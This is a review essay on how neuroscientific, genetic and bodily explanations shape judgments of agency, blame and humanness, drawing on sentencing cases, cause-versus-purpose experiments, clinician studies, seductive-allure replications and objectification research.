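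Denno (2015) studied 800 US criminal cases from 1992 to 2012 and called the double-edged sword a myth. She found that defense lawyers mostly offered neuroscience as mitigating evidence, especially when a court was choosing between death and prison, and that prosecutors rarely used it to argue that a defendant was dangerous. This is good evidence of how lawyers use neuroscience but weaker evidence of how judges and jurors react to it, because a juror can hear mitigating evidence and privately conclude that the defendant is dangerous.

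At least one judge expressed that worry openly. In the Arizona murder case of Jeffrey Landrigan, the defense pointed to a genetic predisposition to violence. In Psychiatric News' *As Genetic Data Increase, How Will Courts Respond?*, Appelbaum paraphrases the judge as responding that the idea of a "remorseless, genetically programmed killer" was hardly a reassuring argument against a death sentence.

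The best-known successful genetic defense was in Italy. Abdelmalek Bayout admitted stabbing a man to death in 2007, and the trial court reduced his sentence to just over nine years because he was mentally ill. In 2009 an appeal court in Trieste cut it by another year. Feresin (2009) reported in *Lighter sentence for murder with 'bad genes'* that experts had identified several variants linked to violence, including the low-activity form of MAOA, and that the judge found the MAOA evidence particularly compelling. *Behavior Genetics and Agent Responsibility* points out that the court specified this reduction separately from the one for his illness.

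That separation makes Bayout's case unusually informative, but we still can't tell from it what the court would have done without the genetic tests. The same experts had also examined his brain and mental state, and the judge might have found another reason to take a year off his sentence. Judges also write their reasons to justify a decision, and those reasons may not include what actually led them to it.

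Comparing many cases doesn't solve the problem either, because lawyers choose when to introduce the evidence. They are most likely to pay for a brain scan when the client faces execution or decades in prison. If defendants with scans receive 25 years on average and those without receive 10, the scans might still have shortened every sentence, because the first group might have received 30 years without them. The records also leave out scans that showed nothing useful and that the lawyer never mentioned. Farahany relied on appeal opinions, which are not typical of trials because most convictions never lead to a written one.

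Researchers have since done similar surveys in several other countries, and *An empirical study of the use of neuroscience in sentencing* (2023) reports one from New South Wales. Larger numbers of cases make the patterns more reliable but do not remove the problem of selection. *Bio-behavioral scientific evidence alters judges' sentencing decision-making* cites research by Khalid and colleagues (2024) in which judges were more likely to be lenient for organic brain disorders than for psychological trauma. Judges may think that a damaged brain leaves a defendant with less choice. But they also doubt diagnoses of trauma, suspect that some defendants are pretending, and question whether the trauma led to the crime, so a visible injury could lead to a shorter sentence simply because it is harder to fake.

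## Choosing between a cause and a purpose

A judge who is more lenient toward defendants with brain damage than toward those with trauma may think that a biological cause leaves less for a psychological cause to explain. Court cases can't show whether people generally reason this way, because judges and jurors also care about punishment and danger. Experiments on imaginary plants, animals and tools remove those concerns, so they can show whether people treat a mechanism and a purpose as competing explanations when nobody is to blame. But people may reason differently about a thief, because a thief has intentions and a plant doesn't.

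### Accepting both explanations

If a purpose is shorthand for a causal history, as Wright proposed, it doesn't conflict with a mechanism. Lombrozo and Carey (2006), in *Functional explanation and the function of explanation*, found that people understand purposes causally. Their participants accepted a purpose as an explanation only if it had helped to bring about the thing it explained. "Rain exists for plants to grow" doesn't qualify, since rain would fall whether or not plants needed it.

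Heussen (2010) tested whether learning a cause weakens belief in a function. According to Lombrozo and Gwynne, Heussen's participants discounted functions in favor of mechanisms, but only for artifacts. One possible reason is that an artifact's feature has a purpose only if somebody meant it to have one, and a physical cause can suggest that nobody did. For example, a dent where the thumb goes on a metal mug might be a grip, but someone who hears that the owner dropped the mug will doubt it. Hearing about the gene behind an animal's camouflage doesn't raise the same doubt, because evolution produces camouflage through genes.

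Lombrozo and Gwynne looked for competition between causes and purposes in the inferences that people draw. In their first experiment, each of 252 people learned about one imaginary organism or artifact, such as the narp, a plant whose speckles come from a gene and attract pollinating butterflies. When asked why narps have speckles, people could mention the gene, the butterflies or both. Across all the items, 193 people gave a function and 91 gave a mechanism, so at least 32 must have given both.

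Participants then read about two more speckled plants. One had the same gene as the narp but used its speckles for camouflage, and the other had a different gene but used its speckles to attract butterflies. Participants rated, for example, how likely each plant was to have very dense speckles if narps did. People who had explained the narp's pattern by its function gave ratings about 0.9 points higher, on a 9-point scale, for the plant with the same function. Those who had mentioned the mechanism did not give significantly higher ratings for the plant with the same gene.

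People who already thought that function mattered might have been more likely to mention it, so the researchers supplied the explanation in a second experiment with 484 people. Some participants read that narps have speckles because of the gene, and others read that narps have them to attract butterflies. Ratings for items with the same function averaged 6.07 after functional explanations and 5.69 after mechanistic ones, a small effect (*d* about 0.28). Ratings for items with the same mechanism were nearly equal (5.57 and 5.67).

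If the two kinds of reasoning compete, people who rely heavily on shared mechanisms should rely less on shared functions, and the correlation between the two ratings should be negative. It was 0.05 in the first experiment, and 0.21 and −0.04 in the two parts of the second. Only the correlation of 0.21 was significant. These results show no sign of strong competition, but some people choose high numbers whatever the question, which could hide weak competition.

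The explanations people read did affect what they mentioned later. Participants read two explanations and then explained two new items themselves. Those who had read mechanistic explanations gave an average of 1.23 functional explanations, compared with 1.51 among those who had read functional ones, even though everyone had learned the new items' functions. The effect was not clearly weaker when the examples were artifacts and the new items were organisms, or the reverse. Someone who has just heard about neurons might likewise not mention a thief's motive when explaining why he stole, but still believe he had one. Researchers who only count how often people mention motives could mistake this change of emphasis for a change of belief.

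### When a purpose makes the mechanism matter less

Stating a purpose can also reduce people's interest in a mechanism. Liquin and Lombrozo (2018), in *Structure-function fit underlies the evaluation of teleological explanations*, asked 178 adults to compare two explanations of animal traits such as thick fur. Both appealed to natural selection, but one described in more detail how it had worked. Participants rated their preference from −3 (strongly preferring the less detailed explanation) to 3 (strongly preferring the more detailed one). When both explanations also stated what the traits were for, the average preference for detail was 1.8 points lower, more than one standard deviation. Adding a sentence that did not mention a function had no significant effect.

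Stating a function may already imply that natural selection was at work, so further detail would add little. Liquin and Lombrozo therefore ran a version in which the detail was about genes and proteins. Learning that large paws help an animal balance on rocky ground doesn't imply which protein makes them large. The average preference for detail still fell from 0.92 to 0.02 when the explanations included a function.

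Liquin and Lombrozo propose that people judge such explanations by structure-function fit, or how well a trait's form suits its job. Thick fur, for example, suits keeping warm but not spotting prey. In an experiment with 161 adults, ratings of fit predicted which explanation people preferred better than five other ratings did, including how important the function was for survival. In a parallel experiment, the animals' features had meaningless names such as "dorastic mintels", and stating a function no longer significantly reduced the preference for detail. This suggests that people need to see the link between structure and function, but the evidence is weak because the difference between the two experiments was not significant.

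People readily accept explanations that combine a cause with a purpose. When 201 adults in another experiment rated how satisfying single explanations were, those that gave both natural selection and a function averaged nearly 6 out of 7. The researchers had told participants to assume the explanations were true, so the lower interest in detail doesn't mean anyone doubted the mechanism. People may have felt they needed less detail about it. Liquin and Lombrozo compare this to Dennett's example of an alarm clock, which a person can set without knowing the physics that makes it ring.

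They also describe a similar result for intentions, from a 2010 experiment by Lombrozo. When someone meant to bring about an outcome, people's judgments of whether he caused it depended less on how it physically happened. For example, if a man wants his neighbor's boat to drift away, it matters less whether he pushes it or unties its rope. Knowing the intention makes the mechanism less important to the listener, which is the opposite of what Malcolm feared. A mechanistic description may therefore have little effect on people who already know what the agent wanted.

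A good fit can also lead people to accept a purpose that doesn't exist. Liquin and Lombrozo asked 171 adults to judge statements such as "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe". Participants accepted 52% of the false purposes. When there was no time limit, each additional point of perceived fit on a 7-point scale roughly doubled the odds of accepting a false purpose. People who combine a mechanism with a purpose are therefore not always reasoning well, since they may add a purpose that the mechanism never served.

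### Science and God as opposites

Preston and Epley (2009), in *Science and God*, found a sharper opposition between science and God, each of which can be offered as an explanation for everything. Half of the participants read that certain scientific theories were good explanations, and the other half read that the theories raised more questions than they answered. Participants then sorted words as positive or negative on a computer (Live Science, *God and Science*). Just before each word, the screen showed "science", "God" or a neutral word for 15 milliseconds, too briefly for them to notice. Sorting "great" faster after "God", for example, counted as a favorable automatic reaction to God.

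Participants who had read that the theories explained little reacted less favorably to "science" and more favorably to "God". In a second experiment, using God as an explanation had the same effect. The effect did not seem to depend on participants' religious views. Preston told the University of Illinois News Bureau that science and religion must conflict at some point if both are ultimate explanations.

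The experiments measured how favorably people reacted to two words, not what they believed. Someone could feel warmer toward God after reading about a weak theory without thinking that God explains any more than before. The contrast with the narp is still useful. The gene explains how the narp's speckles form but not why they helped the plant, which leaves something for the butterflies to explain. A person who expects either science or God to account for the whole universe leaves nothing for the other to explain. A believer who thinks that God works through physical laws has room for both explanations and should see less conflict.

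### Biological and psychological causes in the clinic

The same rivalry can affect how clinicians see their patients. Miresco and Kirmayer (2006), in *The Persistence of Mind-Brain Dualism in Psychiatric Reasoning About Clinical Scenarios*, sent questionnaires to the 270 psychiatrists and psychologists in McGill University's psychiatry department. Those who replied read descriptions of patients and rated how intentional and controllable the behavior was, how responsible and blameworthy the patient was, and how important biological and psychological causes were. When they thought a problem was more biological, they tended to think it was less psychological and to hold the patient less responsible.

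Stephen Morse, the critic of the "psycholegal error", and Douglas Mossman objected that the clinicians might have been judging how capable each patient was of rational behavior. A patient who can't respond to reasons seems less responsible whether the cause is biological or psychological. *Drs. Miresco and Kirmayer Reply* answers that such judgments wouldn't explain why ratings of biological and psychological causes moved in opposite directions.

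But the choice of patients might explain the inverse correlation. A clinician could rate one patient's problem 6 for biology and 2 for psychology, and another's 2 and 6, because she thinks they have different illnesses. Her ratings would be perfectly inversely correlated even if she didn't believe that evidence of a biological cause is evidence against a psychological one. To test for that belief, researchers have to hold the illness constant.

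In *The Influence of Framing on Clinicians' Judgments of the Biological Basis* (2015), Kim, Ahn and colleagues gave 74 practicing clinicians symptoms described either in the abstract, as in a diagnostic manual, or as they appeared in a particular person. The difference is like that between "repeated checking" and a woman who goes back to her front door six times before work. The clinicians rated the same symptoms as more biological and less psychological when the description was abstract.

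This trade-off can't be due to comparing different illnesses. It may still be partly reasonable, because a description of a particular person can include circumstances that suggest a psychological cause. *The effect of abstract versus concrete framing on judgments* (2017) reports five further experiments, which found the same pattern for both everyday behavior and mental disorders. Concrete descriptions made behavior seem less biological, but more psychological only on some measures, so the two ratings are not simply opposite ends of one scale. The framing also changed how well people expected treatments for the disorders to work.

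Whether a biological cause should lead a clinician to give less weight to a psychological one depends on how the two are related. If a grieving man is depressed and a blood test shows an underactive thyroid, which can cause depression, his doctor has reason to think that grief played a smaller part. Another man might avoid parties because classmates once humiliated him, and a scan might show that his brain responds strongly to unfamiliar faces. That response may be how the memory of the humiliation affects him now. If so, the scan is not evidence against the psychological explanation.

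Biological explanations can also change how clinicians feel about a patient. In *Effects of biological explanations for mental disorders on clinicians' empathy*, Lebowitz and Ahn (2014) gave 343 US clinicians (Reuters Health, *Biological psychiatric problems garner less empathy*) stories about fictional patients with social phobia, schizophrenia, depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder, along with biological or psychosocial explanations of their symptoms. The clinicians felt less empathy when the explanation was biological. This is surprising if biological explanations reduce blame, since we might expect people to feel more sympathy for a patient who isn't at fault.

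Lebowitz and Ahn suggest that biological explanations reduce clinicians' empathy by making patients seem governed by abnormal genes or brain chemistry instead of their own agency. Another possibility is that these explanations make the condition seem permanent. The Norwegian journal Psykologtidsskriftet mentions both possibilities. It also reports that biological and psychosocial explanations distressed clinicians equally, so distress does not account for the difference in empathy. Empathy is only indirect evidence about agency, because a clinician can feel less empathy for a patient without thinking that the patient has less control.

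The effect recurred in a follow-up where every explanation included both biological and psychosocial causes but one kind dominated, so mentioning both is not enough to prevent it. According to the British Psychological Society, Lebowitz and Ahn think clinicians may keep their empathy if they understand that biology constantly interacts with other factors. A list of causes doesn't explain that interaction, and a mostly biological list implies that the patient's experiences mattered less.

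### Which account this favors

A mechanism seems to compete with a purpose or reason when people think the mechanism could have produced the result without it. The dropped mug and the underactive thyroid are mechanisms of this kind, but the narp's gene is not. This favors explaining away over explanatory exclusion, which predicts that any sufficient physical cause will displace a purpose. The evidence against exclusion is limited, though, because participants may not have thought of the gene as a complete cause, and the purpose of a leaf pattern differs from an intention.

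Intuitive dualism may still be needed to explain the clinical results. Mental health professionals know that thoughts depend on the brain, yet they tended to treat biological and psychological causes as alternatives. They may do this because of dualism, or because they picture the biological cause as separate from the patient's thoughts, like a thyroid problem. To help distinguish these explanations, researchers could tell them that the man's brain response is how his memory makes him avoid parties. Dualism would be the better explanation if they still gave his memory less weight than they did before hearing about the brain response, but if they gave it as much weight, they had been discounting it because they took the brain response to be a separate cause.

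## Why brain explanations satisfy readers

People might also accept a mechanistic explanation in place of a reason because they find it more satisfying. Someone who feels that underactive frontal lobes explain a man's outburst may not ask what he was angry about. Research on this possibility begins with the seductive allure effect, people's tendency to rate an explanation higher when it includes irrelevant neuroscience.

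### Good and bad explanations

Weisberg, Keil and colleagues (2008), in *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, gave people descriptions of psychological findings and asked how satisfying they found an explanation of each, from −3 to 3. One finding was the "curse of knowledge". People who know a fact, such as the capital of Connecticut, overestimate how many others know it. They might guess 80% when the true figure is about half. The researchers wrote four explanations, paraphrased here:

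| | Without neuroscience | With neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| Good | People find it hard to take another point of view, so they assume that others know what they know. | Scans trace the curse to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People find it hard to take another point of view, so they assume that others know what they know. |
| Bad | People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. | Scans trace the curse to frontal-lobe circuits involved in self-knowledge. People make more mistakes about what others know than about what they know themselves. |

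The bad explanation is circular, because it only repeats that people misjudge what others know. Mentioning the frontal lobes doesn't help, since it doesn't explain why people guess too high rather than too low. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* points out that most of the added neuroscience merely restated the finding in brain terms.

The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a cognitive neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups preferred the good explanations. Adding neuroscience made the bad explanations more satisfying to the novices and students, but not to the experts. It made the good explanations less satisfying to the experts.

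In *Superfluous Neuroscience Information Makes Explanations of Psychological Phenomena More Appealing* (2015), Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues noticed a problem with how the explanations were worded. In the original bad explanation, "because" led straight into the repetition, so the circularity was easy to see. In the version with neuroscience, "because" led into the brain circuit, and the repetition came in a separate sentence. Readers may have liked this version better only because its circularity was harder to spot.

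Fernandez-Duque and colleagues therefore left each explanation unchanged and added the neuroscience in a final sentence. Among 91 students, the added sentence still raised ratings of the explanations by 0.88 points on a 7-point scale. It helped good explanations about as much as bad ones.

### Pictures of the brain

*Seeing is believing* (McCabe and Castel, 2008) is the source of the claim that brain scans sway the public. Weisberg and colleagues' experiments are often cited as evidence for it, but their participants saw no pictures. In McCabe and Castel's first experiment, 156 students read articles about invented studies, one of which concluded that watching television improves arithmetic because both activate the temporal lobe. Students rated the reasoning as slightly more sensible when an article came with a brain image than when it came with a bar graph or no picture. However, the image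 contained more information than the graph, since it showed where in the temporal lobe the activity was.

A second experiment, with 128 students, compared the brain image with a less recognizable map of brain activity. The difference was small and not significant on the usual two-sided test (*p* about 0.07). In the third experiment, 108 students read a BBC article about using brain scans to detect lies. Those who saw an image agreed more strongly that scans could serve as a lie detector (*d* = 0.40).

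In *On the (non)persuasive power of a brain image*, Michael, Newman and colleagues (2013) repeated the third experiment ten times, with 1,971 people in total, because it had produced the largest effect. Only one of the ten repetitions found a significant difference. Combined with the original data, the repetitions suggest that an image raises agreement by 0.07 points on a 4-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.14), compared with the original estimate of 0.26.

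Hook and Farah likewise found little or no effect of brain images in three experiments with 988 people. Farah told Munoz, a press officer at the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, that the result was reassuring. But according to the radio station KNKX (2013), findings by Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that images can persuade people under some conditions, perhaps when the image is prominent and readers have little other information.

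To find out whether the public had simply grown wary of neuroscience since 2008, Michael and colleagues also repeated the test of neuroscience text five times. Four of the repetitions showed a significant effect. Combined with the original result, the five repetitions suggest that irrelevant neuroscience makes a bad explanation 0.40 points more satisfying on a 7-point scale. The effect is roughly 0.4 standard deviations for text, compared with roughly 0.1 for images.

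The difference may arise partly because McCabe and Castel added images to articles that were already about the brain, so the text had already had its effect. This would explain why, in Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' experiment, a brain image raised ratings by only 0.05 points when the explanation already included a sentence about the brain. But neither experiment shows what an image would do to an explanation that doesn't otherwise mention the brain.

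### Length and jargon

Adding neuroscience to the original explanations also made them longer, and people tend to prefer long explanations. In *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) separated the effects of length and neuroscience by writing a short and a long version of every explanation. They padded the long versions without neuroscience with empty psychological wording. The 204 students and 177 online workers rated long explanations 0.22 points higher than short ones, and explanations with neuroscience 0.23 points higher than those without. The two effects were independent, so length can't account for the appeal of neuroscience.

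In the team's second study, participants saw a good and a bad explanation side by side and could choose either one or call them equal. They chose the good one 63.5% of the time when neither mentioned the brain and 72.0% when both did. When only the bad one mentioned the brain, they chose the good one 51.7% of the time. Most of this drop came from undergraduates. One participant said an answer seemed "more factual because it is talking about brain parts and stuff". Others complained that naming a brain area didn't explain why anything happened.

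A third study tested whether technical vocabulary made brain explanations more satisfying. Some explanations used plain terms such as "brain scans" and others used terms such as "fMRI scans" and "parietal lobe". Readers found both kinds more satisfying than explanations without neuroscience, and the jargon made no further difference.

### Prestige or a deeper level?

Neuroscience could also impress people because it is prestigious. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues tested this by ending explanations with irrelevant facts from different fields. One item was about confirmation bias, the habit of favoring evidence for what one already believes. Some of the 96 students read that the task activates the amygdala. Others read that the expression of a stress-related gene affects responses to emotional messages, and others that the number of people in the room matters.

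Neuroscience facts raised ratings by 0.33 points more than facts from the natural sciences and mathematics, and by 0.53 points more than facts from social science. Students admired neuroscience most, but they also admired biology, chemistry and genetics, so prestige alone doesn't easily explain the gap. The researchers suggest that people think of the brain as the engine of the mind, and therefore as the best place to look for an explanation of behavior. Alternatively, a fact about the amygdala may have seemed more relevant than a fact about genes.

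In *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect*, Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor proposed more generally that people like any explanation that refers to a more basic science. They ranked the sciences from most to least basic as physics, chemistry, biology, neuroscience, psychology and social science. They then wrote explanations that either stayed within one science or added irrelevant information from the next more basic one. For example, one set explained why male anole lizards bob their heads faster when they see another male. A good explanation was that they are defending their territory, and the version with irrelevant information added that aggression goes with high testosterone.

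The 259 participants rated the lower-level explanations 1.26 on average, compared with 1.04 for the others. Within individual sciences, however, the effect was clear only in psychology. It was weaker in physics, chemistry, biology and neuroscience, where it fell just short of significance. In social science, people liked explanations less when they included psychology. A general preference for lower-level explanations should have raised those ratings too. The evidence therefore supports some preference for lower-level explanations, which is strongest when neuroscience is used to explain psychology.

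This result is compatible with the weak effect of gene facts in the earlier experiment. Neuroscience is the level directly below psychology, but genetics and physics are further down, and readers may not see how they connect to a mental habit.

In *Intentional Use of Logically Irrelevant Neuroscience Information*, Leong and McKenzie (2020) suggest, more charitably, that readers may assume a writer who mentions the brain has a reason to, and so conclude that the information is relevant. That is a sensible way to read most explanations. If this assumption fully explains the effect, the effect should disappear when readers learn that someone added the brain sentence at random.

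### How well the effect has held up

Bennett and McLaughlin combined 60 experiments from 28 publications, with about 13,800 participants. They found a small effect that is very unlikely to be due to chance. The effect varied a good deal between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to the result of any particular one.

The effect was larger when the same people rated explanations with and without neuroscience. They could compare the two and notice what the neuroscience added. The experiments already described show the same pattern. In two of Fernandez-Duque and colleagues' experiments, each student saw both kinds of explanation, and neuroscience raised ratings by 0.88 and 0.48 points. In the studies by Michael and colleagues and by Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, each person saw one kind, and neuroscience raised ratings by 0.40 and 0.23 points. A newspaper reader usually sees a single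 explanation, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide to everyday life.

Text had a larger effect than images, perhaps because most images accompany text that already mentions the brain. The effect on people's satisfaction and sense of understanding was also larger than the effect on jury verdicts or on how convincing people found the material. A juror can feel that a scan helps her understand a defendant and still think the evidence proves his guilt. A verdict is also a cruder measure, because a small shift in a juror's opinion will rarely change it.

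Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) report an exception in *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*. Between 2008 and 2022, 887 science students at the University of Göttingen each rated one version of the curse-of-knowledge explanation on a scale from −2 to 2. Adding neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28 and barely changed that of the bad one (−0.04 to 0.07). The students responded to the good explanation much as the experts had in 2008. But they all rated the same item, and the results varied considerably from year to year.

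The team then ran a preregistered online study with all 18 findings. The 430 participants ranged from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. As in the original experiments, irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mostly among those with less expertise (*p* < 0.001). However, it did not raise ratings of bad explanations significantly more than those of good ones. The researchers had hoped for 1,000 participants, so they may have missed a modest difference.

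Other studies also suggest that neuroscience makes most explanations slightly more satisfying, rather than mainly disguising bad ones. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that it helped good and bad explanations equally, and Hopkins and colleagues found only weak signs that it helped bad ones more. People could still choose a bad explanation over a good one if only the bad one mentions the brain.

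### Satisfaction is not a judgment about agency

None of these experiments measured how much agency people attribute to anyone. Participants rated explanations of findings, mostly about abilities and errors that nobody intends, such as babies' grasp of simple arithmetic. The experiments also added neuroscience to a psychological explanation, so participants could like the neuroscience without rejecting explanations that appeal to a person's reasons.

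The reason a brain explanation satisfies people should affect whether it makes an act seem less intended. If people think of the brain as the engine of the mind, they will probably take a neural explanation to describe how a wish leads to an act, which gives them no reason to doubt the wish. But Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins suggest that people may instead be intuitive dualists who are surprised to learn that the brain is involved at all. They might then see the neural cause as a rival to the wish. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues found that students who believed in dualism or free will were no more drawn to neuroscience than other students. This counts against the dualist account, though questionnaires can fail to detect intuitions.

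People may also accept neuroscience selectively. According to Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins, *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations* found that people thought more highly of neuroscience research when its conclusions matched their existing beliefs. The study had no comparison group that read no neuroscience, so it can't show how much the neuroscience itself contributed to their opinions. If the pattern is real, though, it fits people's reluctance to accept genes as a cause of bad behavior.

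Researchers could test whether finding a brain explanation satisfying leads people to give less weight to a person's reasons. They could tell all participants why a man did something, add an irrelevant sentence about his brain for half of them, and ask how satisfying the explanation is and how intentional the act was. If satisfaction has this effect, the added sentence should make the explanation more satisfying and the act seem less intentional. *Free Will and the Brain Disease Model of Addiction* comes closer to this test than the studies of satisfaction do, because it examined how neuroscience affects the free will that people attribute to someone with an addiction. It reports only a modest impact and considers the possibility that neuroscience has less influence than both supporters and critics of the brain-disease model have claimed.

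## Seeing people as machines or as bodies

Describing someone's brain or body could also make them seem less of an agent by changing what kind of being they appear to be, even if the description gives no new cause for their actions. *Dehumanization* (Haslam, 2006) reviews many complaints of this kind, including the psychiatrist Thomas Szasz's charge that biological psychiatry treats people as defective machines.

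### Animals and machines

Haslam argues that "human" has two meanings, so there are two ways to deny that someone is fully human. The word can refer to what separates people from animals, such as self-control, civility and complex thought. It can also refer to human nature, meaning what seems typical of human beings, such as emotion, warmth and curiosity, whether or not animals share it. In-Mind's *Human, or Less than Human?* gives politeness as an example of a trait that is uniquely human but not part of human nature, and curiosity as an example of the reverse.

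People liken others to animals when they seem to lack uniquely human traits, and to machines when they seem to lack human nature. Haslam calls the second way of seeing people mechanistic dehumanization.

| | Likening people to animals | Likening people to machines |
|---|---|---|
| Traits denied | Self-control, civility, moral sense, complex thought | Emotion, warmth, curiosity, depth, individual agency |
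| How the person seems | Coarse, unintelligent, driven by instinct | Cold, rigid, passive, interchangeable |
| Observer's typical reaction | Disgust or contempt | Indifference |
| Typical explanation of behavior | What the person desires | Causes other than the person's reasons |

The evidence for two separate meanings of humanness is fairly good. In three studies by Haslam and colleagues, the traits participants rated as more uniquely human were not the ones they rated as more central to human nature. In a timed association task, people linked artists more with animals and businesspeople more with machines, although neither group is usually a target of prejudice.

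In Haslam's account, a machine-like person lacks agency in the sense of a will of their own. Researchers on mind perception use "agency" to cover planning and self-control, which Haslam counts as uniquely human. A ruthlessly efficient manager might therefore score high on agency in a mind-perception questionnaire and still strike people as a robot.

Haslam connects mechanistic dehumanization with how people explain behavior. He cites research by Malle in which people mentioned reasons less often, and background causes more often, when explaining other people's behavior than when explaining their own. But people know less about other people's reasons, so they may mention causes without seeing anyone as a machine.

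### Writing about a woman's appearance

Experiments on objectification test whether attention to someone's body makes them seem less human. Heflick and Goldenberg ran the experiment in *Objectifying Sarah Palin* (2009) about four weeks before the 2008 US presidential election. They asked 133 undergraduates to write about either Palin, the Republican candidate for vice president, or the actress Angelina Jolie. Some wrote about the woman's appearance and others about her as a person.

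Students who wrote about appearance rated the woman as less competent (4.4 compared with 4.9 on a 7-point scale, *p* = 0.03). They also seemed to consider her less human. Heflick and Goldenberg measured this indirectly by asking each student to rate how well 25 traits described the woman, then how essential each trait was to human nature. The average correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.25 for students who wrote about appearance and 0.43 for the others.

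Pacific Standard's *Peeling Away the Media Reaction to 'Objectifying Sarah Palin'* points out that Palin was equally attractive in both conditions and only the students' focus differed, though many news stories reported that her good looks had hurt her. The effect on voting was also weaker than the headlines suggested, as the writing task did not significantly change how many students intended to vote for Palin's ticket (*p* = 0.07). Students who wrote more about her appearance were less likely to support the ticket, but those who already opposed her may have chosen to write about her looks.

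Bernard et al. (2015) cite similar findings by Loughnan and colleagues (2010), whose participants attributed fewer mental states, such as intentions, to people shown in a sexualized way. *Seeing Eye to Body*, a review of this research, concludes that attention to women's bodies causes people to perceive the women like objects without minds.

### Less agency but more feeling

Gray, Knobe and colleagues (2011) argue in *More Than a Body* that attention to a person's body changes the kind of mind people see in that person. They expected this attention to lower ratings of agency but raise ratings of experience, the capacity to feel. In three of their six experiments, participants saw a photograph of a person and rated how capable the person was compared with the average person, from 1 (much less capable) to 5 (much more capable).

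| Participants | Photographs compared | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| 159 | Face only, then face and upper body | 3.23, 2.90 | 3.38, 3.65 |
| 527 | Clothed, then naked | 3.26, 2.92 | 3.18, 3.28 |
| 66 | Clothed, then in a sexual pose | 2.92, 2.58 | 2.91, 3.45 |

The pattern was the same each time, and in the two larger experiments it held for photographs of both men and women. Gray and colleagues also proposed that the total amount of perceived mind stays the same, but their largest experiment doesn't support this. Nakedness lowered perceived agency by 0.34 points and raised perceived experience by only 0.10, so the average of the two fell slightly, from 3.22 to 3.10.

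The photographs may also have given participants information about the people in them. The naked portraits showed adult film stars, and one of the agency questions was how capable the person was of acting morally. A participant who disapproved of posing naked could have given a low rating for that reason alone.

Another experiment avoided this problem by using the same photographs of women's faces throughout. Its 28 participants rated one woman in each pair for attractiveness and the other for professionalism, then compared the two women's mental capacities. They judged the woman they had rated for attractiveness to have less agency and more capacity for experience than the other. Each difference was about a quarter of a point on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. This is the cleanest evidence that attention alone has an effect, but the sample was very small.

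To test whether the change affects behavior, Gray and colleagues had participants choose tasks for a partner, who was secretly working with the researchers. In 40 of the choices, one option was to give him an electric shock. Participants who had seen a photograph of him shirtless chose 8.0 shocks on average, compared with 13.7 among those who had seen him dressed. The effect is large (*d* about 0.8), but with 35 people in the analysis, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 1.5.

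Gray and colleagues explain their results by a form of dualism that separates reasoning from the body and its feelings and desires. On this view, people see someone who seems especially bodily as more like an animal than a machine. That conflicts with Heflick and Goldenberg's finding that attention to appearance makes women seem to lack human nature. Gray and colleagues suggest that hostility toward the person may explain why some studies find that the person also seems less capable of feeling. The studies also use different measures, and a woman can seem fully capable of pleasure and pain but still seem shallow.

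### Attention to a body and a physical cause

Objectification experiments and studies of mechanistic explanation both emphasize a person's physical side and measure whether agency ratings fall. But the objectification experiments change what observers attend to without offering a rival cause for the person's actions, so explaining away (discounting one cause after learning of another) can't account for their results.

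In one of Gray and colleagues' experiments, 83 participants read about Michael, who has double-jointed wrists and a heart rate of about 80 beats a minute, and Jeffrey, who remembers names by association and makes mental maps when he drives somewhere new. Both men then leave a restaurant without paying. Participants tended to say that Jeffrey deserved more blame, even though Michael's heart rate doesn't explain why he left without paying. When a mugger attacked both men, participants tended to say that Michael suffered more.

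Both differences were under half a point on the scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Participants also had to choose between the men, so the bodily facts may not have lowered Michael's blame. Instead, Jeffrey's memory tricks may have made him seem cleverer and therefore more to blame.

If attention to the body lowers blame, a brain scan could do so in court even if jurors thought it explained nothing. The evidence from mock trials suggests otherwise, since Blakey and Kremsmayer's participants blamed an attacker no less when testimony described his frontal lobes. But a description of frontal lobes may not make people think of feelings the way bare skin does. Researchers could test whether attention has an effect by also asking participants how much pain the defendant can feel. Attention to his body should raise that rating. If the scan only explains away his actions, there is no reason to expect the rating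 to change.

### Does a low rating deny someone's humanity?

One objection to this research is that a low score on a humanness scale may not mean that participants doubt the person is human. In the experiment with faces and upper bodies, the lower agency rating was 2.90, where 3 means "equally as capable" as the average person, so participants were describing an ordinary human being with slightly less self-control than most.

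Low ratings could also reflect dislike, because warmth and curiosity are flattering traits. Some evidence counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. Heflick and Goldenberg controlled for how positively each student had written about the woman, and the effect remained. Haslam reports that students attributed more human nature to themselves than to the average student, and that wanting to look good did not explain the difference. He also cites research in which people attributed fewer complex emotions to outsiders than to their own group, whether the emotions were pleasant or unpleasant.

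People who are openly hostile to a group often credit it with distinctively human abilities. Propaganda that compares a minority to rats may also accuse it of plotting to take over the banks, which requires abilities that rats lack. The comparison may therefore express contempt rather than a belief about what kind of creature the victims are.

Haslam would reply that dehumanization is a matter of degree. In his usage, it occurs whenever people attribute less humanness to others than to themselves or their own group, even if they never think of anyone as an animal or a machine. This makes the concept easier to measure, but it also means that what a study reports as "dehumanization" can be quite mild. It is safer to interpret the ratings as evidence about the particular traits people were asked to rate.

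### Machines that seem to have feelings

Humanlike machines might also lead people to see one another as more like machines. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) base this prediction on research about how an example changes judgments of a category. For example, thinking about a politician involved in a scandal lowers people's trust in politicians generally. Similarly, if a robot seems to have a somewhat humanlike mind, people may include it when they think about what humans are like. Because the robot still seems to have less of a mind than a person, including it lowers their view of people.

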